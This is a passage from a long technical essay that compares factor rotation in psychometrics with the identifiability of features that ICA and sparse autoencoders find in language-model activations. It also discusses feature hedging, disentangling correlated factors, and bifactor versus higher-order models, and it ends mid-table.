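Independence is the harder condition for correlated factors to meet. If verbal and spatial ability correlate at .5, they are not independent, and no method that requires uncorrelated factors can recover them. Varimax has this requirement, and so does the usual form of ICA, which removes all correlations before searching for a rotation. Even if skewed or sparse data showed two clear streaks 60 degrees apart, these methods would still draw their axes at right angles. *Beyond independent component analysis* (2025) weakens the independence requirement a little, requiring only that knowing one source does not change the expected value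 of another. Sources that meet this weaker condition are still uncorrelated, and non-bell-shaped distributions are no longer enough to fix the axes.

### The trace in language models

Activations seem to be far from bell-shaped along some directions. Liu and Han (2026), in *ICA Lens*, recorded a million activation vectors at each layer of GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base, and measured the kurtosis along three sets of directions. Along random directions, the activations were close to bell-shaped, as expected of sums of many small contributions. Kurtosis was clearly higher along the dictionary directions of public SAEs, and highest along the directions that ICA found.

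ICA searches for directions with high kurtosis, so finding them mainly confirms that the method worked. The SAE result is more informative because SAE training does not reward kurtosis. It suggests that activations contain unusual directions that two quite different methods can detect. It does not show that the network learned these directions, since a direction that responds to a single rare token would also have high kurtosis, and random networks contain such directions too.

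The two methods also do not agree on a single set of axes. Liu and Han report that many ICA directions resemble SAE directions, while others match no single SAE feature well. They also found that ICA directions with higher kurtosis tended to need less context, which they measured by cutting each text down to its last few tokens and checking whether the direction was still active. A feature that depends on a long passage may therefore be harder to find by looking for high kurtosis, even if the network relies on it heavily.

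The fitting was often unstable. On the raw activations of GPT-2 Small, all directions settled in only two of the twelve layers. Liu and Han raised this number to eight by scaling every activation vector to the same length, and to ten by also accepting layers in which 95 per cent of the directions had settled. Very large activations on a few tokens explain part of the instability. Another possible reason is that the activations along some directions are nearly normally distributed, in which case the data would hardly constrain those directions.

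ICA also cannot return more directions than the activation vector has entries. Under superposition, there are more features than entries, and Comon's rule about bell-shaped factors does not carry over. Wang and Seigal (2024) derived the exact condition for recovering the mixing matrix in this case in *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis*, but they still assume that the sources are independent.

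### Uniqueness theorems for dictionaries

Sparsity can also fix the axes, and it doesn't require the features to be independent. If only one feature is active on each input, the activation vectors lie on lines through the origin, one for each feature, and these lines are the dictionary directions. If two features are active at a time, the vectors lie on planes. The plane for features 1 and 2 meets the plane for features 1 and 3 in a line, which is the direction of feature 1. The same argument works with more active features, as long as enough different combinations occur.

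Spielman, Wang and Wright (2012), in *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries*, studied dictionaries with as many directions as dimensions. They assumed that there is no noise and that features are active at random and independently, with strengths as likely to be negative as positive. If each feature is active on 5 per cent of inputs, a mixture of two features is active on nearly 10 per cent, so the original features are the sparsest that anyone can build from the data. They proved that, for *n* dimensions and a constant times *n* log *n* inputs, almost certainly no other dictionary is as sparse as the original, apart from changes in the order and scale of its features. For 512 dimensions, *n* log *n* is about 3,200. This is close to the minimum, since every feature has to appear at least once.

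Their algorithm provably finds that dictionary only with many more inputs, and only if the number of features active at once is at most about the square root of the number of dimensions.

SAEs usually have more directions than dimensions. For this case, Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, proved uniqueness under three main assumptions: there is no noise, no input has more than *k* active features, and the dictionary satisfies the spark condition, which means that two different codes with at most *k* active features never produce the same activation vector. Any dictionary that reproduces enough data with codes this sparse must then be the original, up to order and scale, and the theorem does not need to assume that it satisfies the spark condition.

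The difficulty is getting enough data. The theorem needs *k* + 1 inputs, with random strengths, for every possible set of *k* features. For an SAE with 4,096 directions, 40 of them active at once, that is about 10⁹⁸ inputs. Hillar and Sommer say their figures are sufficient but not necessary, and cite experiments in which far less data was enough.

Later work relaxed several of these conditions. Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, extended the guarantees to noisy data, where the recovered directions are close to the originals but not identical. They also showed that some or all directions remain recoverable when the dictionary violates the spark condition, when the researcher overestimates its size, or when only a modest number of feature combinations occur. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) gives conditions that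 need no probabilistic assumptions and allow the number of features to be unknown, but still require few active features per input and nearly perpendicular directions.

A unique dictionary can still be unreadable. Hillar and Sommer describe an experiment in which researchers scrambled small patches of photographs by multiplying them by a random matrix, then learned a dictionary from the result. The dictionary directions looked like noise, but the codes matched those of the unscrambled patches.

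### Which assumptions real activations break

The spark condition is practically impossible to check for a large dictionary. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) notes that the calculation is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast as dictionaries grow. Researchers often use coherence instead, which is the largest cosine similarity between any two directions, ignoring sign. If the coherence is μ, the spark condition is guaranteed to hold when (2*k* − 1)μ is less than 1. But any 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions have a coherence of at least .0325, so this guarantee covers at most 15 active features. An SAE with 40 might still have unique codes, and a random dictionary of this size would satisfy the spark condition. With noise, though, the activation vectors produced by two codes must differ by more than the noise.

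Real dictionaries are much further from perpendicular than this minimum. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, says high coherence is probably unavoidable in language models, partly because their features are correlated. One remedy it describes is to fine-tune the language model together with an SAE whose directions must be perpendicular. This makes the features easier to identify, but they belong to the modified model, and someone who wants to understand the original still has to show that it uses the same ones.

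The design of SAEs adds to the problem. Nelson and colleagues point out that most SAEs allow only positive codes, so their dictionaries often contain pairs of nearly opposite directions, which have a coherence close to 1. The simple encoder may also fail to find the sparsest code, even if the dictionary is right. They prove that two SAEs will still approximately agree on directions and codes if their reconstruction error is low, the directions that are active together are close to perpendicular, and the combinations of active directions are varied enough. The second condition is milder than the classical ones because it concerns only combinations that occur in the data.

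Experiments by Nelson and colleagues show how much the assumptions matter. They built artificial 768-dimensional activations from 4,096 random directions, with 40 active at a time, then trained SAEs from different random starting points and matched up their directions. The average cosine similarity between matched directions was .61 for standard SAEs. It rose to .999 when they allowed negative codes, penalised overlap between directions active together, and gave the encoder five steps instead of one. On activations of the same size from the language model Pythia-160M, standard SAEs reached .81 and those with all three changes reached .80. Nelson and colleagues blame the training procedure for the remaining disagreement. They may be right, but the theorem applies only when the reconstruction error is small, and the error was .148 on Pythia, compared with .001 on the artificial data.

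The way features occur together also differs between artificial and real data. Spielman and colleagues assumed that features occur independently, but topics, languages and writing styles plainly do not. Correlation alone need not prevent the data from fixing the axes. Suppose that two features are each active on 5 per cent of inputs and correlate at .5. Both are then active on 2.6 per cent of inputs, but each is active without the other on 2.4 per cent, and those inputs still show its separate direction. If the two features never occur apart, no input shows either direction separately. If their strengths also rise and fall in proportion, the data contain only their sum. If their strengths vary separately, the data show the plane that contains both directions, but sparsity gives no reason to prefer one pair of axes in that plane, so the axes can again be rotated within it.

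## Whether correlated factors can be kept apart

Psychologists who rotated their factors also had to decide whether to let the factor scores correlate. Thurstone and Raymond Cattell allowed correlated factors, while J. P. Guilford and Hans Eysenck preferred uncorrelated ones. Both kinds of rotation reproduce the same table of correlations, so psychologists could not use the table to choose between them, and each side had to argue from how it wanted to use the factors.

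### Guilford and Eysenck against Thurstone and Cattell

The dispute covered both abilities and personality. *Low Correlations between Intelligence and Big Five Personality Traits* notes that Guilford, Eysenck and Cattell all studied both with essentially the same procedures. Guilford began with extraversion. He and his wife Ruth wrote thirty-five questions about it and analysed the answers by Thurstone's new method. According to a biographical memoir from the National Academy of Sciences (2024), the Guilfords found several distinct traits instead of one, and later studies of this kind led to thirteen personality factors. For intelligence, Guilford classified abilities by mental operation, content and product, which gave 120 combinations, and treated each combination as a factor uncorrelated with the rest.

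When factors are uncorrelated, the squared loadings of a test add up to the share of its variance that the factors explain, so each factor accounts for a definite part. If a test instead loads .5 on each of two factors that correlate at .5, the explained share is .25 + .25 + .25, and the last .25 comes from the correlation and can't be assigned to either factor alone. The correlation between two factors also changes with the people tested and with the rotation criterion, which is a reason not to build a theory on it.

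The case for correlated factors is that real causes are seldom exactly uncorrelated. Height and weight correlate, but nobody would replace them with two uncorrelated mixtures of the two. Thurstone let the dimensions of his boxes correlate for the same reason.

Eysenck's position was closer to Cattell's than the labels suggest. Eysenck accepted that narrow traits correlate, but held that two broad dimensions, extraversion and neuroticism (a tendency to anxiety and unstable moods), are independent of each other. Cattell preferred to work with sixteen narrower, correlated factors, but one can also factor-analyse the correlations among those factors.

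Suppose that the factors sociability and liveliness correlate at .5, as do worry and moodiness, and that neither of the first two correlates with either of the last two. A factor analysis of these four factors gives two uncorrelated broad factors. If the loadings are equal, each narrow factor loads √.5 ≈ .71 on its broad factor. A question that loads .8 on sociability therefore loads .8 × .71 ≈ .57 on the broad factor behind sociability and liveliness, which could be called extraversion. When Cattell analysed his own factors in this way, the two largest broad factors were "exvia", or outgoingness, and anxiety, which are close to Eysenck's two dimensions.

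Much of the disagreement was therefore about which level to work at. Cattell and his student John Horn took the same position on intelligence. According to *Overemphasized "g"*, they stopped at broad, correlated abilities and thought these more informative than a single general factor above them.

### Random theories and Guilford's data

Guilford's theory of intelligence specified in advance which tests should load on which factor, and his group rotated the factors towards that specification. Psychologists call this Procrustes rotation, after the robber in Greek myth who stretched or cut his guests to fit the bed. The method has respectable uses. *On Great Ape Personality Structure* recommends it for checking whether the factors found in one group of chimpanzees reappear in another, and keeps the axes uncorrelated to limit overfitting. The target there comes from other animals, and the rotation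 is used to find how closely the two groups' factors can match.

Horn and Knapp (1973), in *On the Subjective Character of the Empirical Base of Guilford's Structure-of-Intellect Model*, tested Guilford's procedure of rotating factors to fit a theory by applying it to theories that were certainly wrong. They made up these theories by assigning tests to factors at random, and rotated Guilford's own data to fit them. The random theories received about as much support as Guilford's.

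Almost any data can partly support a theory with many factors. For example, an analyst might prescribe a random pattern of loadings for one factor in a battery of 45 tests with 15 factors. By a rough calculation, if the analyst may point the axis anywhere in the space of the factors, the best match has an average cosine of about .57 with the prescribed pattern. (A cosine of 1 means the two patterns are proportional, and 0 means they are unrelated.) With only 3 factors, the average would be .24. Requiring all 15 factors to be uncorrelated lowers the 15-factor average only to about .5.

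Success also depends on the standard used. *On Great Ape Personality Structure* cites a rule that counts a cosine between .85 and .94 as fair similarity and anything lower as no similarity. Random theories would nearly always fail to meet this standard. Counting the tests that load at least .30 on their intended factor is far more lenient.

Horn had used random data for comparison before. In a note for Psychometrika, John McArdle describes how Horn compared 65 measures of ability, taken by 297 people, with a table of random numbers of the same size. A popular rule had given sixteen factors for the real data, but only nine were stronger than those in the random numbers. Guilford published a reply to the 1973 paper, and Horn and Knapp answered it under the title "Thirty wrongs do not make a right".

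Their result discredits the evidence for Guilford's theory but does not show that the theory is false. Confirmatory factor analysis is a fairer test, because the data can contradict the theory. *Guilford's Facet Theory of Intelligence* (1981) used it on seven of Guilford's data sets to compare his model with a rival, testing each with correlated and with uncorrelated factors. The uncorrelated versions did not fit, and of the correlated versions, Guilford's fitted better than the rival. The results therefore favored his classification of the tests but not his insistence that abilities are uncorrelated. That same year, Guilford himself proposed higher-order abilities, which require the narrower ones to correlate.

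### Ten rotations of 24 tests

*An Integrated Framework for Assessing Interpretability in Exploratory Factor Analysis*, published in October 2026, measures how much is gained by letting factors correlate. It applied ten rotations to the 24 mental tests that Holzinger and Swineford gave to 301 schoolchildren. It scored each result from 0 to 1 by combining the share of the tests' variance that the factors explain with how far each factor's loadings concentrate on a few tests. Rotation doesn't change the share of variance explained, which is .46 in every case, so the scores can differ only in how concentrated the loadings are.

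The five uncorrelated rotations scored between .437 and .440, and the five correlated ones between .483 and .489. The table lists varimax and the correlated rotations. The typical correlation is the root mean square over the six pairs of factors, and the failed checks are violations of a numerical version of Thurstone's rules for simple structure.

| Rotation | Score | Typical correlation between factors | Failed checks |
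|---|---|---|---|
| Varimax | .440 | 0, by requirement | not reported |
| Oblimin | .483 | .31 | 11% |
| Geomin | .484 | .35 | 3% |
| Bentler | .488 | .42 | 14% |
| Infomax | .489 | .44 | 7% |
| Promax | .488 | .48 | 15% |

Correlated factors have a built-in advantage because uncorrelated solutions are a special case of correlated ones, and with four factors the analyst can choose twelve numbers instead of six. The size of the advantage is more informative because it differs between data sets. On 26 personality questions answered by 2,794 people, letting the factors correlate raised the best score only from .478 to .496. On Boston housing statistics, the score rose from .511 to .601. The personality factors were also less correlated than the housing factors, which fits Eysenck's view of broad personality dimensions better than Guilford's view of abilities.

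But the table does little to settle how strongly the four abilities correlate, because five rotations with almost the same score give typical correlations from .31 to .48. Geomin does best on the checks for simple structure, but that is a reason to choose it only if the checks can be trusted.

### Two kinds of right angle

Orthogonal factors have uncorrelated scores, whereas orthogonal features have directions at right angles. The four tests in the previous section (vocabulary, reading, puzzles and mazes) show how much these two properties can differ.

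In the model whose factors correlate at .5, the verbal factor has loadings of .8, .8, 0 and 0, and the spatial factor has loadings of 0, 0, .8 and .8. The dot product of these two columns is 0, so they are at right angles. In the model with uncorrelated factors, the columns are (.77, .77, .21, .21) and (.21, .21, .77, .77). Their dot product is .64 and each has a squared length of 1.28, so the cosine between them is .64/1.28 = .5. Making the factor scores uncorrelated therefore gives the loading columns a cosine equal to the original correlation between the factors.

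| Loadings on the four tests | Correlation between scores | Cosine between loading columns |
|---|---|---|
| (.80, .80, 0, 0) and (0, 0, .80, .80) | .5 | 0 |
| (.77, .77, .21, .21) and (.21, .21, .77, .77) | 0 | .5 |
| (.69, .69, .69, .69) and (.40, .40, −.40, −.40) | 0 | 0 |

All three solutions reproduce the same correlations. The last has both uncorrelated factors and orthogonal loading vectors, and principal axes always provide such a solution. Its factors are a general one and a contrast between verbal and spatial tests, which is the furthest of the three from simple structure. Someone who requires both properties has to give up the factors most people would want.

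The 60-degree angle between the arrows for the correlated factors describes people's scores. The columns of loadings, which correspond to directions in a dictionary, are 90 degrees apart in the same model, so the picture of the arrows can mislead here.

Interpretability research confuses the terms the other way, using "correlation" to mean overlap between directions. *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (2026) describes a "factor correlation" experiment that builds each true direction from a random part and a part that all directions share. Enlarging the shared part makes the directions overlap more, but it does not make the strengths of two features more correlated, because the features active on each input are chosen uniformly at random. The paper also warns that with this much overlap, one learned direction can resemble several true ones, which makes recovery scores hard to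 compare.

### When angles do follow correlations

The correlation between features and the angle between their directions are separate properties in general, but training can connect them. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small autoencoders on twelve artificial features in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*. The features were arranged like the months of the year, with neighbours correlated. When the code had fewer than six dimensions, the network placed the features around a circle in the order of their correlations. With six to ten dimensions, it arranged them in opposite pairs. With twelve, each feature's direction was at right angles to all the others. The correlations were the same in every case, so a right angle between two features in the largest network does not show that they are independent.

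Prieto and colleagues then used real text. They recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each of 1.6 million chunks of Wikipedia, and trained an autoencoder to store these lists in far fewer dimensions. The network reconstructs the value of word *i* from

‖wᵢ‖²fᵢ + Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)fⱼ + bᵢ,

where fⱼ is 1 if word *j* is present and 0 otherwise, wⱼ is its direction, the sum runs over the other words, and negative results become zero. In the standard account of superposition, the sum is interference, which the network has to keep small or filter out. If "December" and "Christmas" tend to occur together, though, a positive product between their directions helps, because the presence of one is evidence for the other.

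With 200 dimensions, words with related meanings formed clusters. The clusters weakened with 800 dimensions and came back when the researchers added weight decay, a training penalty on large weights. Weight decay favours clusters because 10,000 separate directions of length 1 have a total squared length of 10,000, while a network that keeps only the 200 strongest principal components has a total of 200. Prieto and colleagues suggest that this explains the clusters of related features in language models, which developers commonly train with weight decay. That seems plausible, but their autoencoders only had to copy their input, whereas a language model has to predict the next token.

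Correlation between features also affects how much the angles between their directions vary from one training run to another. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) compared small networks trained from ten random starting points by correlating their cosines between all pairs of class directions. The correlation between networks was only about .17 when the inputs were uncorrelated, but between .80 and .92 when all the inputs were correlated. A small angle between the directions of two uncorrelated features may therefore be an accident of training.

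A small angle between two features' directions can therefore be weak evidence that the features occur together, particularly if it recurs in other networks. Whether they occur independently can be established only from their codes, and a right angle is poor evidence that they do.

### Angles depend on the inner product

Even the angle is less of a fact about the network than it appears. At its last step, a language model scores each possible next token *y* by multiplying a vector λ for the context with a vector γ for the token, entry by entry, and adding up the products. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that one can multiply every γ by an invertible matrix A and every λ by A⁻ᵀ without affecting the output, since

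(A⁻ᵀλ)ᵀ(Aγ) = λᵀA⁻¹Aγ = λᵀγ.

The angles between token directions do change. For example, the matrix

A = [ 1 .5 ; 0 .866 ]

leaves the direction (1, 0) where it is and turns (0, 1) into (.5, .866). Two directions that were at right angles are now 60 degrees apart, in a model that makes exactly the same predictions.

Measuring the angle between two vectors requires choosing an inner product, a rule for multiplying vectors that determines lengths and angles. Park, Choe and Veitch (2024), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, proposed one that makes concepts perpendicular if they can vary separately, such as the language of a word and the gender it refers to. They estimated it from the inverse covariance matrix of the token vectors. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) credits this "causal inner product" with uniting in one geometry the directions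 used to detect a concept and those used to steer it.

An inner product of this kind can change which model of the four tests has loading columns at right angles. Suppose we measure angles between the columns using the inverse covariance of the part of the test scores that the common factors explain. The inner products between the columns are then the entries of Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the factor correlation matrix. The columns of the uncorrelated model go from a cosine of .5 to a right angle, and those of the correlated model go from a right angle to a cosine of −.5. When there are two factors, a right angle under this inner product means that the factor scores are uncorrelated.

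The causal inner product does not have that property, because Park and colleagues computed the covariance over the vocabulary, not over the contexts in which a model uses it. A right angle between two concepts under this inner product means that they could vary separately, as French text and female characters can even if they usually occur together in some collection of novels.

*Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) applies the same reasoning to superposition, where the overlap between feature directions, and so the interference calculated from it, depends on the inner product. In the middle of a transformer there is less freedom to choose the inner product, since normalisation steps divide each vector by its length and only rotations preserve lengths. Rotations also preserve angles, so the ordinary angle is somewhat meaningful there. *The Linear Representation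 Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis that networks represent concepts as directions is really a family of hypotheses, which differ in "which representations they treat as the same". Someone who treats two networks as the same whenever an invertible matrix connects them cannot treat the angles as findings, because such a matrix can change them.

### Feature hedging

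Correlation between features can change which directions an SAE learns, as well as making the finished dictionary harder to interpret. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) showed that an SAE with too few directions mixes correlated features.

Their simplest case has two features with perpendicular directions and an SAE with room for only one. The first feature is present on 25 per cent of inputs. The second occurs only together with the first, on 5 per cent of inputs. Ideally the SAE would learn the first feature and ignore the second. But suppose its direction tilts by an angle θ from the first feature towards the second. Leaving out the constant vector b, the average squared error is

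.20 sin²θ + .05(1 − sin 2θ).

The first term comes from inputs that contain only the first feature, which the tilted direction reconstructs slightly wrongly. The second comes from inputs with both features, which it reconstructs better than the untilted direction does. For a small tilt, the added error grows with θ² and the reduction with 2θ, so some tilt always lowers the total error. The minimum is at about 13 degrees, where the error has fallen from .050 to .038 and the second feature has .24 times the weight of the first. In the SAE that Chanin and colleagues trained, this ratio was about a quarter.

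The correlation between these two features is .40, and much weaker ones are enough. The researchers varied how often the second feature occurred with and without the first:

- At a correlation of about .13, the SAE mixed in some of the second feature when the penalty on active codes was low, and learned the first feature cleanly when it was high. A tilted direction also responds when only the second feature is present, and a strong penalty makes that expensive.
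- At about −.11, it mixed in a negative amount of the second feature. A higher penalty didn't help, because a negative amount never makes the direction more active.
- When the features were independent, the direction was clean, though the constant vector b absorbed the average of the second feature.

When the SAE had room for two directions, it learned both features correctly, whether they were positively or negatively correlated. Correlation alone therefore did not cause the errors, which came from having fewer directions than features. Chanin and colleagues think that SAEs on language models almost certainly have too few directions as well, since even very large ones seem to miss features.

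A factor analyst would recognise the problem as keeping too few factors. A single factor for the four tests loads equally on all of them and so blends verbal and spatial ability. Tom Swift's three components blended the dimensions of his metal boxes in much the same way. A factor analyst can usually add factors until the leftover correlations are negligible, but nobody knows how many directions that would take for a language model.

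The true features of language models are unknown, so Chanin and colleagues looked for an indirect sign of hedging. They trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, added 64 new directions to each, and continued the training. If an old direction had contained part of a feature that now got its own direction, the old direction should lose that part and shift along the new one. They compared this shift with the shift along random directions, and with the shift in a copy of the SAE that had the same extra training but no new directions. The excess over these baselines was largest in SAEs with 4,096 directions or fewer. It fell as the SAEs grew, but was still above zero at 65,536 directions.

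In one case they added a single direction, which responded to style sheets in the code of web pages. The old direction that lost the most responded to "rel", an attribute that web pages use mainly to link to style sheets. Hedging should affect related pairs like this one. The overall measure is less conclusive because activation vectors vary much more in some directions than in others. Two training runs may therefore drift apart along directions that matter in the data and hardly at all along random ones, which could account for some of the excess.

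Chanin and colleagues suspect that hedging is one reason SAEs do worse than simple classifiers trained on labelled examples, though they did not test this directly. But a direction that contains a quarter of a second feature would respond less cleanly to the first, and steering the model with it would affect both.

Making the dictionary larger reduces hedging but worsens absorption, in which a general direction fails to activate because a more specific one activates in its place. In a toy example with one general and three specific features, the two faults have opposite effects on the encoder. Chanin and colleagues made them nearly cancel by using a nested SAE, in which the first few directions must also reconstruct the input alone, and adjusting the weight of this requirement. On Gemma-2-2b, the adjustment improved several benchmark scores but not all, and there is no reason to expect one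 setting to suit every pair of features.

### Earlier work on disentangling correlated factors

Researchers working on image models had faced a similar problem some years before. They wanted "disentangled" codes, in which each entry stands for one property of a picture, such as the size of an object or the angle of the camera. Most used variational autoencoders (VAEs), which compress a picture into a short list of numbers under the assumption that the numbers are independent. The standard sets of test pictures fit this assumption because their makers had combined every value of each property with every value of the others.

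In *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020) introduced correlations into three image collections and trained 4,260 models. Their example of a realistic pair is foot length and body height, which one can imagine varying separately but which correlate in any group of people. In one collection, of coloured objects in a room, they made object size correlate with viewing angle and scored how hard it was to separate the two properties in the code. Without correlation the score was .08, about the same as for other pairs. It rose to .13, .26 and .38 as the correlation grew stronger, while the other pairs stayed at .09. The effect was much smaller in the other two collections, with scores of .17 against .13 and .20 against .16 at the strongest correlation.

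When size and angle were strongly correlated, the models typically used one entry of the code for both increasing together and another for one increasing as the other decreased. These are the general factor and the contrast from the four tests, and they appear for much the same reason: the method requires uncorrelated scores. Träuble and colleagues proved a version of this that also covers nonlinear codes. If the true properties are correlated but the model assumes independent entries, a model with one entry per property would produce combinations that are rare or absent in the data, such as large objects at small angles. The model can match the data perfectly only by mixing the properties, so training it to match the data works against separating them.

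The models still retained the information, though. One of them could encode and reconstruct combinations of size and angle that it had never seen, and it placed them where a linear extension of the training pattern would predict. It had found the right plane but had the wrong axes within it. A linear regression using labels for just 100 pictures, less than .02 per cent of the collection, was enough to correct the axes, reducing the score of .38 to .17 and the score of .26 to .10. A thousand labels brought little further improvement.

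Pairs of pictures that differed in a single property worked better still. The researchers did not tell the models which property had changed, and the pairs preserved the correlation in the data, so a change in size was usually slight. The models still often separated the properties perfectly. Correlated properties can still vary slightly one at a time, and these small changes are enough to show each property's axis.

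*Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support* (2022) replaces independence with a weaker assumption, that every combination of values is possible, however rare. For example, tall people with small feet are unusual, but they exist. During training, the method compares the codes that occur with all the combinations one could form from their entries, and penalises the model for combinations far from any real code. Because many properties together have too many combinations to check, it can also compare them two at a time. Dorrell and colleagues later found that a similar condition, about which combinations of values occur, determines when an efficient network should give two variables separate neurons.

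The weaker assumption still fails when some combinations of factors never occur. In the strongest setting of Träuble and colleagues, large objects never appear at small viewing angles. In text, the meanings of features often rule out certain combinations. A passage cannot mention Paris without mentioning a city, so collecting more text will not supply that combination.

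## General factors: higher-order and bifactor models

When psychologists let the factors in a battery of mental tests correlate, the correlations are nearly always positive. Many psychologists attribute these correlations to a general factor, which they can add to the model in two ways. In a higher-order model, the general factor acts on the narrower factors, which act on the tests. In a bifactor model, which Holzinger and Swineford introduced in 1937, the general factor acts on every test directly. Each test usually also depends on a group factor, such as a verbal one, that doesn't correlate with the general factor.

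The two models differ in what they imply about causes. Suppose a child's general ability improves while her verbal ability stays the same. In the higher-order model her vocabulary score would not change, because general ability affects vocabulary only through verbal ability. In the bifactor model it would rise.

The narrow factors also have different meanings in the two models. Verbal ability in the higher-order model includes the part that comes from general ability, while the verbal group factor in the bifactor model covers only the verbal differences that remain among people of equal general ability. A gifted child with a good but not exceptional vocabulary could be above average on the first and below average on the second.

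### The Schmid-Leiman transformation

In 1957 Schmid and Leiman showed how to rewrite a higher-order model in bifactor form. Suppose a vocabulary test loads .8 on verbal ability, V, which loads .7 on general ability, *g*. If all the factors have variance 1, then

vocabulary = .8V + e

V = .7*g* + u.

General ability accounts for .7² = .49 of the variance of V, so the remainder u has a variance of .51 and a standard deviation of .714. We can therefore write u as .714s, where s is a group factor with variance 1. Substituting for V gives

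vocabulary = .8(.7*g* + .714s) + e = .56*g* + .57s + e.

The test's general loading is .56 and its group loading is about .57. Their squares add up to .64, or .8², so the transformation has only split the variance explained by verbal ability into a general part and a group part. Applying the transformation to weaker verbal tests gives a regular pattern.

| Loading on verbal ability | General loading | Group loading | Ratio |
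|---|---|---|---|
| .80 | .56 | .57 | .98 |
| .60 | .42 | .43 | .98 |
| .40 | .28 | .29 | .98 |

The ratio is .7/.714 for every verbal test, because a test's own loading multiplies both numbers and cancels. If spatial ability loaded only .5 on *g*, the ratio for every spatial test would be .5/.866, or .58. This is the proportionality constraint: within a group, the general loadings must be proportional to the group loadings. (The general-factor model of the four tests met this constraint, with loadings of .57 and .57 throughout.)

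The bifactor model drops the higher-order model's constraint on loadings. A test of verbal analogies, for example, may load .70 on the general factor and only .30 on the verbal group factor. Yung, Thissen and McLeod (1999), in *On the Relationship between the Higher-Order Factor Model and the Hierarchical Factor Model*, proved that higher-order models are special cases of a broader class of models with unconstrained loadings. They also proved that each model in this class is equivalent to a higher-order model in which the general factor has some direct effects on the tests.

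With the numbers above, the analogies test's group loading of .30 corresponds to a loading of .42 on verbal ability (.30/.714). Through verbal ability, *g* contributes .42 × .7 = .29 to the test's general loading, so the remaining .41 must be a direct effect. If verbal ability loaded .5 on *g* instead of .7, the same general and group loadings would imply an indirect effect of .17 and a direct effect of .53. If it loaded 0, the whole effect would be direct, which is the bifactor model. All these versions fit the data equally well, provided that the other verbal tests can have direct effects too. A bifactor model that fits better than a higher-order one is therefore evidence that proportionality fails somewhere, but not that the general factor acts directly on every test.

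Asparouhov and Muthén (2026), in *A Unification of Second-Order and Bi-Factor EFA*, used this equivalence to build an estimation method. Among the versions that fit equally well, the method selects for simple loadings on the narrow factors and small direct effects. This is a reasonable convention, but like any rotation criterion, it is a preference that cannot be tested against the correlations.

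How much researchers can test with the data depends on how many loadings they fix in advance. For twelve tests in three groups of four, the bifactor model has 24 loadings. The higher-order model has 15, twelve for the tests and three for the narrow factors, so it has nine additional constraints that the data can contradict. But Asparouhov and Muthén show that if the tests may load freely on all the narrow factors, adding a general factor above them never makes the fit worse, because rotation can always compensate. Researchers therefore cannot use fit to tell whether the general factor belongs there.

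### Why better fit did not settle the question

In published comparisons on mental tests, the bifactor model has fitted better than the higher-order model more than nine times out of ten. The bifactor model has fewer restrictions, so it can always fit at least as well. Researchers therefore compare the two using fit indices that adjust for the number of parameters, and many took the bifactor model's better scores on these indices as evidence for it.

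Murray and Johnson (2013), in *The limitations of model fit in comparing the bi-factor versus higher-order models*, asked whether the comparison was biased. They simulated data sets of 500 people from a higher-order model based on 21 cognitive tests. One data set followed the model exactly. In the others, some tests also loaded weakly, at about .2, on a second narrow factor, and the unique parts of some pairs of tests correlated at .1 or .2. Neither fitted model included these small complications, which often made the fit indices favour the bifactor model, even though the general factor in the simulation affected the tests only through the narrow factors.

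In a large enough sample, a bifactor model can fit better than a higher-order model just because two tests are timed. Suppose three verbal tests each load .8 on verbal ability, which loads .7 on the general factor. The tests would then correlate at .64, but two of them are timed, which raises the correlation between those two to .69. A bifactor model can reproduce this exactly by raising the group loadings of the timed tests from .57 to .61 and lowering that of the third to .53, without changing their general loadings. A higher-order model can match the same correlations by changing the tests' loadings on verbal ability to .83, .83 and .77, but their general loadings then change in proportion. If the battery also contains spatial tests that load .8 on spatial ability, which also loads .7 on the general factor, the higher-order model predicts that the timed tests correlate with them at .33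 and the untimed one at .30, when all three correlate at .31.

*On the Distortion of Model Fit in Comparing the Bifactor Model* (2016) adds that this also applies to models other than these two. When a model contains a false constraint, misfit generally grows with the size of the violation.

Greene, Eaton and colleagues (2019), in *Are Fit Indices Used to Test Psychopathology Structure Biased?*, ran a larger simulation with data resembling psychiatric diagnoses and symptom counts. They generated the data from three correlated factors with no general factor. They added at most one kind of complication at a time, with a strength of .1, .3 or .5, and used samples of 500 to 40,000 people. More often than not, the fit indices did not favor the correlated-factors model that had produced the data, and no index was reliable in every condition.

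Bader and Moshagen (2022) disputed the charge of bias in *No Probifactor Model Fit Index Bias, But a Propensity Toward Selecting the Best Model*. The stopwatch example suggests how both sides could be right. The bifactor model does describe those correlations better, so it should score better on a fit index, but it would be a mistake to conclude from that score that general ability acts on the tests directly.

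### Fitting models to random data

Another way to judge a good fit is to check how often the same model would fit data with no structure. Bonifay and Cai (2017) did this for questionnaires of seven yes-or-no questions, which have 2⁷ = 128 possible patterns of answers. They made 1,000 data sets of 10,000 simulated respondents each, giving the patterns new random frequencies each time (Bonifay, 2016, *Rethinking Complexity in Item Response Theory Models*). They then fitted five models to every data set.

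*Random Item Response Data Generation Using a Limited-Information Approach* (Suh, Bonifay and Cai, 2025) summarizes an experiment that fitted several models to random data. An exploratory two-factor model and a bifactor model, each with 20 free parameters, fitted best by far. A single-factor model fitted worst, even though it had 21. The number of parameters is therefore a poor measure of a model's flexibility. The experiment did not include the higher-order factor model, so it could not show how much of the bifactor model's usual advantage over it comes from flexibility.

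Bonifay, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing the fitting propensity of factor models*, extended the method to 10,000 random tables of correlations among sixteen variables. They counted how many tables each model could match to within a fixed distance. They set an arbitrary and generous distance because random data almost never meet the usual standards of good fit.

| Model | Free parameters | Random tables fitted |
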